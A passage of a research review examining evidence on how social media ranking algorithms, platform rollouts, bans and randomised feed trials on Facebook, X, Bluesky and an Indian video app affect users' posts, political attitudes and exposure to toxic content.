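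In February 2023, Twitter adjusted its ranking and Musk's tweets suddenly became much more visible. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli, 2024) compared his tweets with President Joe Biden's. From 13 to 16 February, views of Musk's tweets rose far above their normal range, while views of Biden's did not. Viewers were as likely as before to like or otherwise react to Musk's tweets, so he got more reactions because more people saw them. Greater visibility may also explain the German newspapers' gains in 2016.

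Gravino and colleagues then tested whether the extra visibility changed what people wrote elsewhere. For each of Musk's tweets, they counted how often its words appeared in posts about Musk on other platforms in the four days before and after it. They compared 80 tweets from the days of high visibility with 194 from the week before. The words of the more visible tweets appeared 70% more often on Instagram and 62% more often on Facebook. The 10% increase on Reddit was not significant.

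These figures are weak evidence that people adopted Musk's language. The study counted appearances without dividing them by the number of posts, and posts about Musk peaked on all these platforms at the same time. If 100 posts contain the word "rocket" ten times, 170 similar posts will contain it 17 times, even if nobody has changed how they write. Musk was also tweeting about the ranking, so journalists covering that story would have used many of the same words.

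The researchers also found that Google searches for Musk rose sharply for a few minutes on the night of 13 February. They suggest that users were looking up the person who had filled their feeds. A simpler explanation may be that television cameras showed Musk at the Super Bowl in the early hours of that day, European time.

The link to the ranking is clearer for #BlockElon and similar hashtags. Their use rose more than tenfold, and most users who adopted them stopped quoting Musk's tweets. News reports about the ranking helped start this hashtag campaign, so it was partly a response to that coverage and not only to the tweets people saw.

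An earlier change might be more useful for studying ordinary users' language. In January 2023 Twitter began to push people towards the For You feed, then partly reversed this two weeks later, as Fortune (2023) reported. The reversal reached the website before the phone apps. Researchers with records of users' devices could compare the tone of web and phone users' tweets between those two dates, as Moehring compared Apple and Android users.

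### From reactions to beliefs

Most of these studies count likes, shares or comments, and the same counts could result from different changes in belief, or from none. Facebook users who reacted to less news after 2021 may have become less informed, as Talaga and colleagues fear. They may also have become less hostile to their opponents, or read the same news elsewhere and kept the same views. Someone who stopped sharing conspiracy videos in 2019 may have stopped believing them, or may have believed them just as firmly but seen fewer to share.

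Reddit's News tab offered an unusually good chance to study effects on beliefs, because users' phones determined whether they got it. If the same people had been surveyed about their phones, Reddit use and political views before and after June 2018, researchers could have compared changes in belief as Moehring compared changes in posting. Without such data, they can only guess whether, or how, the beliefs of the people who wrote the extra comments changed.

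## Shocks from outside the feed: rollouts, outages, bans and rainfall

Companies choose when to change a ranking, sometimes because of how users are behaving. Facebook's 2018 update, for example, may have been a response to falling engagement. Other events, such as a storm in another city, change what people see for reasons that have little to do with their tastes. Researchers use these events as natural experiments or instrumental variables, but each kind of event changes something different.

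| Event | What it changes | What researchers can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in another city | What friends there write | How friends' posts affect a user's own posts |
| A platform's early spread to some towns | How many residents use it | The platform's effect on a town over several years |
| Outage | Everyone's access, usually briefly | The immediate effect of losing the platform |
| Ban | Access for people who comply | The effect of the ban, including changes in who still posts |
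| Paid deactivation | One person's access, while friends stay | The effect of one person leaving for a few weeks |

None of these events changes the ranking alone.

### Rain and the mood of friends' posts

*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain to test whether moods spread between Facebook friends. Rain in Seattle may make people there write gloomier posts. If their friends in Phoenix, where it is dry, also write gloomier posts on those days, the posts from Seattle are a likely cause.

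The team studied English-speaking users in the 100 largest American cities on 1,180 days between January 2009 and March 2012. They used LIWC to find the share of status updates with positive words and the share with negative words. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how rain changes posts in the place where it falls. A rainy day reduced the number of positive posts by 1.19% and increased the number of negative posts by 1.16%.
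2. For each city and day, use the rain in friends' cities to predict the mood of the friends' posts. The prediction leaves out changes in mood that have other causes, such as the two friends influencing each other.
3. Test whether the predicted mood of friends' posts is related to the mood of posts in the city itself, using only days when that city was dry.

The calculation also adjusts for each city's usual mood and for the date, so a cheerful national holiday does not count as contagion.

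Each additional positive post led friends to write 1.75 more positive posts, and each additional negative post led them to write 1.29 more negative ones. If rain prevented 1,000 positive posts, friends would write about 1,750 fewer positive posts. Positive posts also reduced the number of negative posts friends wrote, and negative posts reduced the number of positive ones.

These totals include friends who live in the same city, but the method cannot measure contagion between them because the same rain falls on them all. The totals therefore assume that nearby friends influence each other as much as distant ones do. The estimate for New York counts only friends in other cities. A rainy day in New York produced about 1,500 more negative posts in the city and 700 more in other cities, or about 0.5 extra posts elsewhere for each extra post in New York.

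Coviello and colleagues found that future rain had no effect on today's posts, which supports the method. Adjusting for how often people wrote about the weather hardly changed the results, so the effect was not just friends discussing the rain.

The main threat is that rain could affect people in dry cities other than through their friends' posts. A storm in Chicago can delay flights across the country and annoy travellers who never see a post from Chicago. Facebook friends also phone and text each other, so a mood could spread between them outside Facebook. But a randomised Facebook trial, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), found that seeing friends' emotional posts is enough to spread emotion.

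The rainfall study is good evidence that exposure changes what people write on the same day. It does not show that the change lasts longer, or that a ranked feed spreads moods more than a chronological one.

### VK and xenophobia in Russia

Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, studied the effect of VK, Russia's equivalent of Facebook, over a much longer period. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users were mostly fellow students. Their friends and relatives at home also joined early, so VK spread faster in cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years. The researchers used the number of students from each city in those years as an instrument for its VK use in 2011. They adjusted for the number of older and younger students from each city,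 since cities with close ties to the university might differ from others for reasons unrelated to VK.

People may hide xenophobic views in a survey, so the team used a list experiment with 4,447 people in 124 cities in 2018. One group saw four neutral statements. The other saw the same four and "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." Participants reported only how many statements they agreed with. The second group's average was about 0.38 higher, which implies that about 38% of people agreed with the extra statement. Only 33% agreed when asked directly.

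A 10% increase in VK users raised the share of people with xenophobic views by 9.5 percentage points. This effect is implausibly large, because it implies that a city with 50% more VK users than an otherwise similar city would have a share about 38 points higher, enough to double the average.

The number of students predicts VK use only moderately well, and such a weak instrument can bias an estimate and make it look more certain than it is. A 90% confidence interval that allows for this problem still lies above zero. The evidence that VK increased xenophobia is therefore stronger than the evidence on the size of the increase. Cities that sent students in exactly Durov's years could also have differed from other cities in ways the researchers did not measure.

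VK did not significantly increase the share of people who openly admitted to xenophobic views. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that polarization made these views more common but also made it riskier to express them. If they are right, a study of users' posts could find no change in language even though beliefs had changed.

VK's effect on hate crimes between 2007 and 2015 depended on how well a nationalist party had done in the city in 2003. Where the party had done best, 10% more VK users led to 21.7% more victims, but there was no clear effect where it had done worst. The increase was especially clear for crimes with several perpetrators, which fits the researchers' theory that VK helped like-minded people find each other, though that could happen without a recommender system.

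### Twitter's early users and votes for Trump

Twitter also spread unevenly. In March 2007 it put up screens at South by Southwest, a technology, film and music festival in Texas, and began to grow quickly. Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, counted the festival's Twitter followers in each American county who had joined the site that month. Counties with more of them still had more Twitter users years later. The researchers adjusted for followers who had joined before the festival, so that the comparison would not just reflect local interest in it.

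"The Effect of Social Media on Elections: Evidence from the United States" estimates that 10% more Twitter users in a county lowered Donald Trump's vote share by 0.2 percentage points in 2016 and 2020. It found no clear effect on earlier presidential elections or on congressional races. Surveys suggest that moderates and independents switched to Hillary Clinton in 2016. Tweets about Trump were 70% more likely to lean Democratic than Republican, which may have helped persuade these voters.

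The main threat is that people in counties with many early users may have been more likely to dislike Trump in particular. This would not have shown up in earlier elections, because he wasn't a candidate, and it might not show up in congressional races either. Fujiwara and colleagues found that, after their adjustments, the number of people who joined in March 2007 was essentially unrelated to a wide range of county characteristics. This makes the threat less likely, but the comparison depends on relatively few places, since only 155 of the 3,065 counties had festival followers who joined that month.

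Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in early 2016, just before the first presidential election in which the researchers found an effect. Trump's candidacy is an obvious alternative explanation, and the county data cannot separate its effect from the timeline's.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for people to browse freely and watch videos. They compared how survey answers changed in regions where 3G expanded at different times, using data from 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017.

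Over the decade, 39% of the population in an average region gained access to 3G. This reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and increased the share of people who thought it was corrupt by 1.4 points. In Europe, where average coverage rose by 53 points, governing parties lost 4.7 percentage points of the vote. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties did not gain.

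Phone companies may have expanded first in regions that were already changing in other ways. Guriev and colleagues therefore also used lightning as an instrument, because power surges make networks more expensive to run and slow their expansion, and found similar results. Lightning depends on climate, though, and regions with different climates may have different economic trends. Several placebo tests provide evidence against explanations based on such regional differences. Future 3G coverage did not predict lower approval, older 2G networks did not reduce it, and 3G did not affect confidence in the local police.

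But 3G gave people access to news sites and messaging apps as well as social media, so these estimates are even weaker evidence about ranking than those for VK and Twitter. Approval fell only where governments did not censor the internet, and it rose in the least corrupt countries. This suggests that people were partly learning how well their governments behaved, which they could do without a ranked feed.

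### Outages and hate crime

Outages show what happens when a platform is briefly unavailable. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook was high, attacks on refugees in Germany increased more in places with many Facebook users. This connection disappeared during major Facebook and internet outages.

The study provides evidence about conduct, not belief. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that hateful posts may affect when people commit attacks without increasing the total number of attacks over a longer period. The posts may also prompt people to act on views they already hold.

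### Bans on outlets and platforms

A ban can last long enough for people to change what they write. On 2 March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union banned the Russian state-backed outlets RT and Sputnik. Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, studied 677,780 tweets about the war by users in seven European countries, some outside the EU. They classed users as "connected" if they had interacted with the outlets or with someone who had. They tested whether the gap between connected and unconnected users changed more inside the EU than outside it.

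The ban reduced connected EU users' pro-Russian tweets by 21.7%. Among all EU users, pro-Russian tweets fell by 13.6% relative to users outside the EU, while total tweets about the war fell by 6.7%. The pro-Russian share therefore fell by about 7% (0.864 ÷ 0.933 = 0.93), and the rest of the decline came from people tweeting less about the war.

Most of the missing tweets would not have named either outlet. EU users also became 17% less likely to tweet about the topics the outlets covered most each day, which suggests that the outlets had been influencing what people wrote about. But the ban may have discouraged some people from expressing views they still held. The arrival of refugees could also have changed opinion in the EU at the same time, although this would not easily explain why the fall was largest among users closest to the outlets. The data cover only the two weeks after the ban,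 because Britain, which was part of the comparison group, then banned the outlets too.

Brazil's Supreme Court ordered a ban on X on 30 August 2024, after the company refused to comply with court orders, and lifted it on 8 October. *A Blue Start* (2025) reports a spike in new Bluesky accounts when the ban began. Some users remained on X, where FGV Comunicação Rio's *Após queda no volume de postagens, debate político no X retoma ao patamar pré-suspensão* counted an average of 140,000 political posts a day during the ban, down from 616,000 in the month before it.

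In *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans*, Ventura, Barrie and colleagues (2026) followed 7,471 politically engaged users from June to December 2024 and estimated their politics from the news they shared. During the ban on X, right-leaning users were 5.8 times as active as left-leaning ones, after adjusting for each user's usual activity. About 9% of the sample never returned to X, and the true proportion may be higher because the researchers could not collect posts from people who had deleted their accounts. The platform was still more conservative nearly three months after the ban ended.

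As with the people who quit Facebook in 2018, a change in who was posting could explain this shift even if nobody changed their mind. The ban is therefore better evidence about who stays on a platform than about how the platform affects its users.

People can also ignore a ban. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that adherence among teenagers fell to about 5% within two months. With so few teenagers complying, researchers would learn little about the effect of leaving social media by comparing places with and without such a ban.

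### Paying people to leave

Deactivation trials avoid many of these problems by assigning access at random. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Deactivation reduced an index of political polarization by 0.16 standard deviations. Views on policy became less polarized, but affective polarization did not change significantly. Participants also knew less about the news.

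Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues ran a larger trial before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some participants deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the control group for one. Effects on issue polarization and affective polarization were close to zero. The earlier result may not hold in every campaign. Many people may also have had firmer views in a presidential election, making those views harder for Facebook to change.

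These trials identify the effect of leaving much more reliably than the rollout studies do, but only for people who leave while others stay. A person who leaves Facebook for a month still talks to friends who use it, and politicians still write posts for it, whereas VK's arrival could change a whole city over several years. A ban also differs from individual deactivation because friends have to leave too. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, note that what people switch to depends on how many others still use a platform.

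### What whole-platform effects reveal about ranking

All the rollout and deactivation studies measure the effect of having a platform at all. That effect has two parts:

platform effect = (ranked feed − chronological feed) + (chronological feed − no platform)

Each term is people's average outcome in that situation. The first bracket is the effect of ranking, including any extra time it leads people to spend on the platform. The second is the effect of everything the platform would offer with a chronological feed, such as contact with friends and posts from pages people follow.

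The effect of a whole platform is an upper limit on the effect of its ranking only if the rest of the platform doesn't have an effect in the opposite direction. In the 2018 trial, the platform effect on polarization was 0.16 SD. If a chronological Facebook would have increased polarization by 0.10 SD compared with no Facebook, ranking added 0.06 SD. If it would have reduced polarization by 0.05 SD, ranking added 0.21 SD, which is more than the platform effect.

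Ranking may well push users in a different direction from the platform as a whole. Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in most of the countries they studied in 2020, yet Fujiwara and colleagues estimate that Twitter as a whole reduced the vote for Trump that year. Both can be true if most of what people saw about Trump was critical and the ranking made it slightly less so. Such opposing effects could also cancel out, so the near-zero effects in the 2020 deactivation trial do not prove that ranking had no effect. A trial could measure the effects of ranking and of the platform separately by randomly assigning people to a ranked feed, a chronological feed or no account.

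## Randomised tests that replace the whole ranking

Researchers can isolate the effect of ranking by keeping people on a platform and assigning their feeds at random. These trials are the best check on the observational findings. Researchers have run them on Facebook, Instagram, X, Bluesky and an Indian video app. Only a small fraction of each platform's users got a different feed, so the trials measure how a ranking affects individual readers while everyone else posts as before.

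### Meta's trials during the 2020 election

In autumn 2020, academics worked with Meta on trials with American users who had agreed to take part. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months, starting in late September. They analysed 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users.

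Participants given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw a larger share of political content. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. The chronological feed did not significantly change participants' affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge.

One possible reason is that the changes offset each other. If both rude and false posts make people dislike their opponents, a feed with fewer rude posts and more false ones might leave that dislike unchanged. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) similarly argues for reordering only the posts suspected of polarizing people, because a chronological feed changes so many things at once that its effects are diffuse.

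Two other three-month Facebook trials, with about 23,000 users each, changed less of the feed. In one, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. Their political attitudes did not change significantly, but they knew less about recent news. Ranking can therefore affect what people believe about events without measurably changing their political attitudes.

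In the other, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content people saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They found no significant effect on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarization, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. This is strong evidence against the idea that one-sided feeds were polarizing these users from month to month. We can infer less from it about the effects that Germano and colleagues estimated for Facebook's 2018 update, because that update also reached the politicians and publishers who supplied the posts.

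### A control feed that changed during the trial

After the November vote, Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that these changes reduced the misinformation seen by the control group in the chronological-feed trial. Readers of the trial might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

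Suppose 3% of posts in the usual ranked feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 4% in a chronological feed. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's figure to 2% during a trial, the measured gap will be two points instead of the usual one. The comparison is still valid for those weeks because users were randomly assigned to feeds, but it no longer represents an ordinary month.

The objection applies less directly to the attitude results. If misinformation in the usual feed polarizes people, a control feed with less of it would have hidden some of that effect. But the measures can't have hidden any of it in the weeks before Facebook introduced them, and by then the participants had used the ordinary ranked feed for years.

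The same problem can affect studies of platforms other than Meta's. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that a platform can change its ranking during any study without telling the researchers.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their trial without X's cooperation. In summer 2023, X let users choose between the ranked For You tab and the chronological Following tab, so the researchers could pay people to stay on one. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to a tab. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

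Before the trial, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. Among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, they compared those who stayed on it with those who switched to the ranked feed. Among the 3,759 who started with the ranked feed, they compared those who stayed on it with those who switched to the chronological feed.

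| Outcome after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of top priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
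| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the ranking on raised the priority people gave to Republican priorities such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points. Scores on this measure come in thirds, so the shift is equivalent to about one person in seven replacing one of three priorities with a Republican one. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

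Gauthier and colleagues combined many questions into one index, which reduces the risk of picking out a few lucky results. About 18% of those who completed the first survey dropped out before the last one, but the rate was nearly the same in both assigned groups, and allowing for selective dropout did not overturn the findings. The effects came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, though the sample is too small to compare these political groups reliably.

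Affective polarization and party attachment did not change in either direction. For people who switched to the ranked feed, the estimated effect on polarization was −0.004 SD, and its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.04 SD. But the polarization measure covers 3,337 participants and leaves out 1,600 of the 2,659 who did not call themselves Democrats, probably because people without a party cannot compare their own party with the other. The result therefore omits many of the people whose opinions could have shifted.

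Several hundred participants agreed to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their ranked and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were about twice as common, at 33.0% and 32.0%. The largest political difference was in who wrote the posts. News organisations' share was 11.3% in the ranked feed and 26.7% in the chronological one, while political activists' share was 27.3% and 21.5%.

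These figures support two audits of X. Wang and colleagues found far fewer news links in its ranked feed later that year, and Morosini and colleagues found that the ranking favoured right-leaning posts in 2024. The trial adds evidence that such a feed can change opinions, but it doesn't show which part of the feed did so, because participants who switched got more conservative posts, more posts from activists and less news at the same time. They also used X more. Adjusting for use did not remove the effects, but this is only a rough check because the feed itself affected use.

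### Whether the two effects really differ

A significant effect of switching on and a non-significant effect of switching off do not prove that the two effects differ, because the second estimate might be too imprecise to show a real effect. Gauthier and colleagues formally test the difference in their supplementary material, and readers can approximate that test from the main estimates.

If the ranking's effect were the same in both groups and fully reversible, switching it off would lower the conservative index by as much as switching it on raised it. The sum of the two estimates would then be about zero. Switching on raised the index by 0.124 SD, and switching off raised it by 0.017 SD, so the sum is 0.141. The p-values of 0.004 and 0.453 imply standard errors of about 0.043 and 0.023. The standard error of the sum is then:

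√(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049

The sum is about 2.9 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance about four times in a thousand if the effects were symmetrical. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of switching off runs from about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which excludes a reversal anywhere near as large as the effect of switching on.

The difference is therefore probably real, but we can't use the randomisation to explain it. Participants had already chosen their starting feed when researchers randomly assigned some of each group to switch. Those who started with the chronological feed had rejected X's default, and on average they were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news.

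Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on characteristics such as age and education, and the asymmetry remained. They also used participants' backgrounds to predict who would have chosen the chronological feed. The effects varied with the feed people had actually been using, but not with that prediction. These checks make age or education an unlikely explanation, but they can't exclude an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, that leads people both to choose a chronological feed and to react differently when they lose it.

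### Why switching off might leave views unchanged

Gauthier and colleagues think the ranking has a lasting effect because it introduces people to accounts they then follow. Suppose a woman switches to the For You tab, sees posts by a conservative activist she has never heard of, and follows the activist. If she later returns to the Following tab, the activist's posts will be there too.

The researchers tested part of this using the follow lists of 2,387 participants. People who switched to the ranked feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than those who stayed on the chronological one. The increase was clearest for conservative activists, and follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change significantly. People who switched the ranking off kept following the same kinds of accounts.

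New follows also changed what the chronological feed showed. Among participants who ran the browser extension at the end of the trial, those who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feed than those who had never switched. The two groups did not differ in this way before the trial. The estimate is based on a small group, because only 599 people ran the extension at the end and about three-quarters of all participants had started with the ranked feed.

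The table also fits the explanation that the feed shifts opinions once and they then stay the same. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along. But the long-term users might have held these views without the ranked feed.

No participant had the ranked feed switched on and then off again during the trial, so the researchers inferred persistence from two groups with different histories. To test persistence directly, they could give chronological users the ranked feed for seven weeks, return a random half of them to the chronological feed, and survey everyone again some weeks later. Resetting the follow lists of some of those who returned would show whether the new opinions last without the followed accounts.

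Follows alone probably don't explain the whole effect. The share of participants with a negative view of Zelensky rose by about 7 points, roughly twice the increase in the share following at least one conservative account. Some participants who already followed such accounts may have followed more of them. Others may have changed their minds and kept their new opinion.

Leaving a platform sometimes changes attitudes when switching off its ranking doesn't. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this could be because people keep following the same accounts when they switch off the ranking but lose them when they leave. The 2018 Facebook deactivation trial, which reduced polarization, fits this explanation. The larger 2020 trial fits less well, since its effects on polarization were close to zero. It found a fall in reported net votes for Trump, but this did not meet the researchers' own threshold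 for significance.

### Random posts for users in India

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a trial that removed personalisation altogether. Kalra worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok, which she calls TipTop, with about 200 million users. From February to December 2023, the platform replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users, while 6 million others kept theirs. Her main results cover the first month and concern 231,814 active Hindi-language users, of whom 63,041 were in the treatment group.

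TipTop's model represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers and picks posts to match. For the treatment group, the platform replaced each user's list with random numbers scattered around the average user's values. Each day's feed was not tailored to any particular user, but over a month it resembled an average user's feed.

Users in the treatment group saw 27% fewer toxic posts, about 14 in the month instead of 19. Kalra counted a post as toxic if Google's Perspective classifier scored it above 0.2, a much lower threshold than the 0.6 Avalle and colleagues used. She chose 0.2 by comparing the scores with the judgements of Hindi readers. She is mainly interested in attacks on India's Muslim minority.

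They also spent 35% less time on the app and viewed 14% fewer posts overall. If toxic posts had remained the same share of the feed, this drop in viewing would have produced about half of the fall in toxic views. Users who had previously seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other platforms, so their total exposure to such content may have fallen by less than their exposure on TipTop.

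The average hides opposite changes:

| | Fifth of users with the least toxic feeds beforehand | Fifth with the most toxic feeds beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts seen with the usual ranking | 10 | 38 |
| Change in toxic posts seen | 3 more | 49% fewer |
| Change in all posts viewed | No reduction | 23% fewer |
| Change in toxic posts shared | No increase | 34% fewer |

The ranking had been keeping toxic posts from some people and showing others many more than average. People newly exposed to toxic posts did not share more of them, which is evidence against the idea that a month of exposure makes people imitate such posts.

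Across all users, toxic shares fell by 20%, less than the 27% fall in toxic views. Kalra reports that the chance of sharing a toxic post after seeing one rose by 18%. Dividing the totals gives a smaller increase of about 10% (0.80 ÷ 0.73 = 1.10). The two figures can differ because averaging each user's ratio gives someone who saw two toxic posts as much weight as someone who saw 50. On either calculation, people who got fewer toxic posts shared a larger proportion of them. Users also searched slightly more, but searches led to too few posts to explain this increase in the sharing rate.

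Nyhan and colleagues found something similar on Facebook, where people shown fewer posts from like-minded sources engaged with the ones they saw at a higher rate. Both results suggest that people's own tastes still shape what they engage with, which partly makes up for what the feed leaves out.

To estimate how much the feed itself matters, Kalra built a model in which people share posts that suit their own taste but also take the feed as a guide to what others find acceptable:

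toxic share of posts shared = (toxic share of feed)^θ × (own taste for toxic posts)^(1 − θ)

Her estimate of θ is 0.16, which implies that halving the toxic share of someone's feed would reduce the toxic share of what they pass on by about 10% (0.5^0.16 ≈ 0.90). The model assumes that each person's taste is fixed, so the estimate isn't evidence that feeds leave tastes unchanged.

Survey evidence addresses that question more directly. Kalra surveyed more than 8,000 of the users, and after the trial those with random feeds held the same political attitudes as those with personalised ones. She could rule out differences of 5 percentage points, which is a tight limit for a phone survey, but she could still have missed a shift as large as the 4.7 points found on X. Only about 40% of the people contacted by phone responded, and the response rate was even lower for the first wave, which was sent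 over WhatsApp.

The Indian trial has three advantages over Meta's. Users had accepted such tests in the terms of service but did not know they were in one, so they had no reason to behave differently. The trial ran in a fairly calm year, without a national election. And TipTop users rarely follow each other, so if the usual ranking had changed their politics in earlier years, the change would have had to persist in their own minds, because it could not easily have persisted through the accounts they followed.

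### Three feeds on Bluesky

Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, built the rankings themselves, so they knew what each one did. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and gave each of them one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed was chronological. Another ranked posts by predicted engagement, using a model informed by Twitter's published code. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", also took engagement into account but lowered the rank of toxic posts and posts by people who post unusually often.

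The engagement-based feed showed people more contentious material than the chronological one. Northwestern University reports that moral outrage and political content increased most, by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the 80% figure probably refers to outrage. Milli and colleagues' audit similarly found more anger in Twitter's ranked feed.

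The third feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. It also contained fewer constructive posts, although the researchers had designed it to promote them. One reason is that the most frequent posters wrote many of the constructive posts as well as many of the toxic ones.

The study focused mainly on what people believe about each other rather than about policies. Compared with users of the chronological feed, users of the engagement-based feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party. Before the election, they were also less accurate in judging how common emotional, moral and partisan posts were on Bluesky as a whole.

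The results on toxic posts are harder to interpret. The researchers had expected people who saw more toxic posts to think others found them more acceptable, but Kellogg Insight reports that users thought their network was less tolerant of such posts than it was. Brady suggests that users had seen the arguments toxic posts provoke and took them as a sign of disapproval. According to a quotation in Northwestern's press release, users thought their network was more tolerant than it was, but the same release calls the direction of the error unexpected, which fits Kellogg Insight's version.

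The chronological feed may also have reduced people's own hostility towards the other party, according to a referee's summary in the paper's peer-review file. This result would differ notably from those of the trials on Facebook and X, but it needs replication. After referees warned that the sample was too small to measure partisan animosity, the team changed it from a main outcome to an exploratory one.

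The feeds did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. This is the closest any of these trials comes to testing whether ranking changes people's own writing, but the result is very imprecise because most participants hardly ever engaged with contentious posts, so a few people could sway the totals. For most kinds of content, the researchers could rule out only falls of more than about 50–70% or rises of more than about 100–175%. The trial could not have detected an effect as small as the 2–3% rise in outrage that Brady and colleagues estimated from tweet histories in their 2021 study.

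The outcome also combines writing a post with liking or sharing someone else's, and it records whether the content was of a certain kind, not how people phrased it. It therefore can't confirm or refute the changes in pronouns, word length and style that Pal and colleagues found among Bluesky users. Researchers could still analyse the style of participants' posts, using each person's writing before the trial as a baseline.

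Participants in the Bluesky trial logged in equally often with all three feeds, whereas people in the Meta and Indian trials used the platforms less without the usual ranking. The Bluesky result is weaker evidence because participants had instructions to keep using the platform. The analysis also left out 166 people who were active in fewer than five of the eight weeks, though relaxing that rule did not change the main conclusions.

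### How null and positive results can both hold

The results of Meta's chronological-feed trial and the X trial conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Nearly everyone in Meta's trial had used a ranked feed for years, so it resembles the half of the X trial in which people switched the ranking off. Switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes in either trial. The X trial did find an effect among people who switched the ranking on, a change Meta did not test.

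Suppose a ranked feed moves new users 0.12 SD to the right in their first few weeks, and the change lasts. A trial that switches the ranking off for long-term users will find no effect, just as it would if the ranking had never affected anyone. The Meta results are consistent with both possibilities, and a trial that switches the ranking on would be hard to run on a platform where almost nobody starts with a chronological feed.

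The trials also measured different kinds of opinion. Someone can become more worried about immigration, or think less of Zelensky, without changing how they feel about Democrats and Republicans. On X, views on current events changed but feelings about the parties did not. Meta's trials did measure opinions on issues, but largely as polarization, the distance between the two sides, which would stay the same if Democrats and Republicans both moved slightly to the right by the same amount.

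Rankings also differ in what they promote. X's ranking in 2023 gave conservative activists more space and news organisations less. On Facebook in 2020, the ranked feed contained less political content and more incivility than the chronological one. There is no reason to expect the two rankings to push opinion in the same direction. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), calls the X findings complementary to Meta's for a similar reason. In his view, the ranking optimises for attention, and any shift in attitudes is a by-product of whichever political content attracts it.

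The X result may also be partly luck. It comes from 1,206 people, far fewer than in any of Meta's trials, and studies of that size tend to overstate the effects they detect. The combined index has a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be a third of the estimate. An effect of 0.04 SD would be compatible with the limits that Nyhan and colleagues set for Facebook, and probably with Kalra's in India, even if effects did not persist. Repeating the switch-on experiment with several thousand users of the chronological feed would help resolve this more than another switch-off trial.

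## Randomised tests that change which posts are shown

Replacing a feed's whole ranking changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them affected the user. Other trials leave the platform's ranking in place and hide, move or add posts of a particular kind. They can show whether seeing more gloomy, rude or hostile posts changes what people write and how they feel about their opponents. They do not measure how many more of those posts the ranking brings into the feed, and the ranking's effect depends on that too.

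### Facebook's emotional contagion trial

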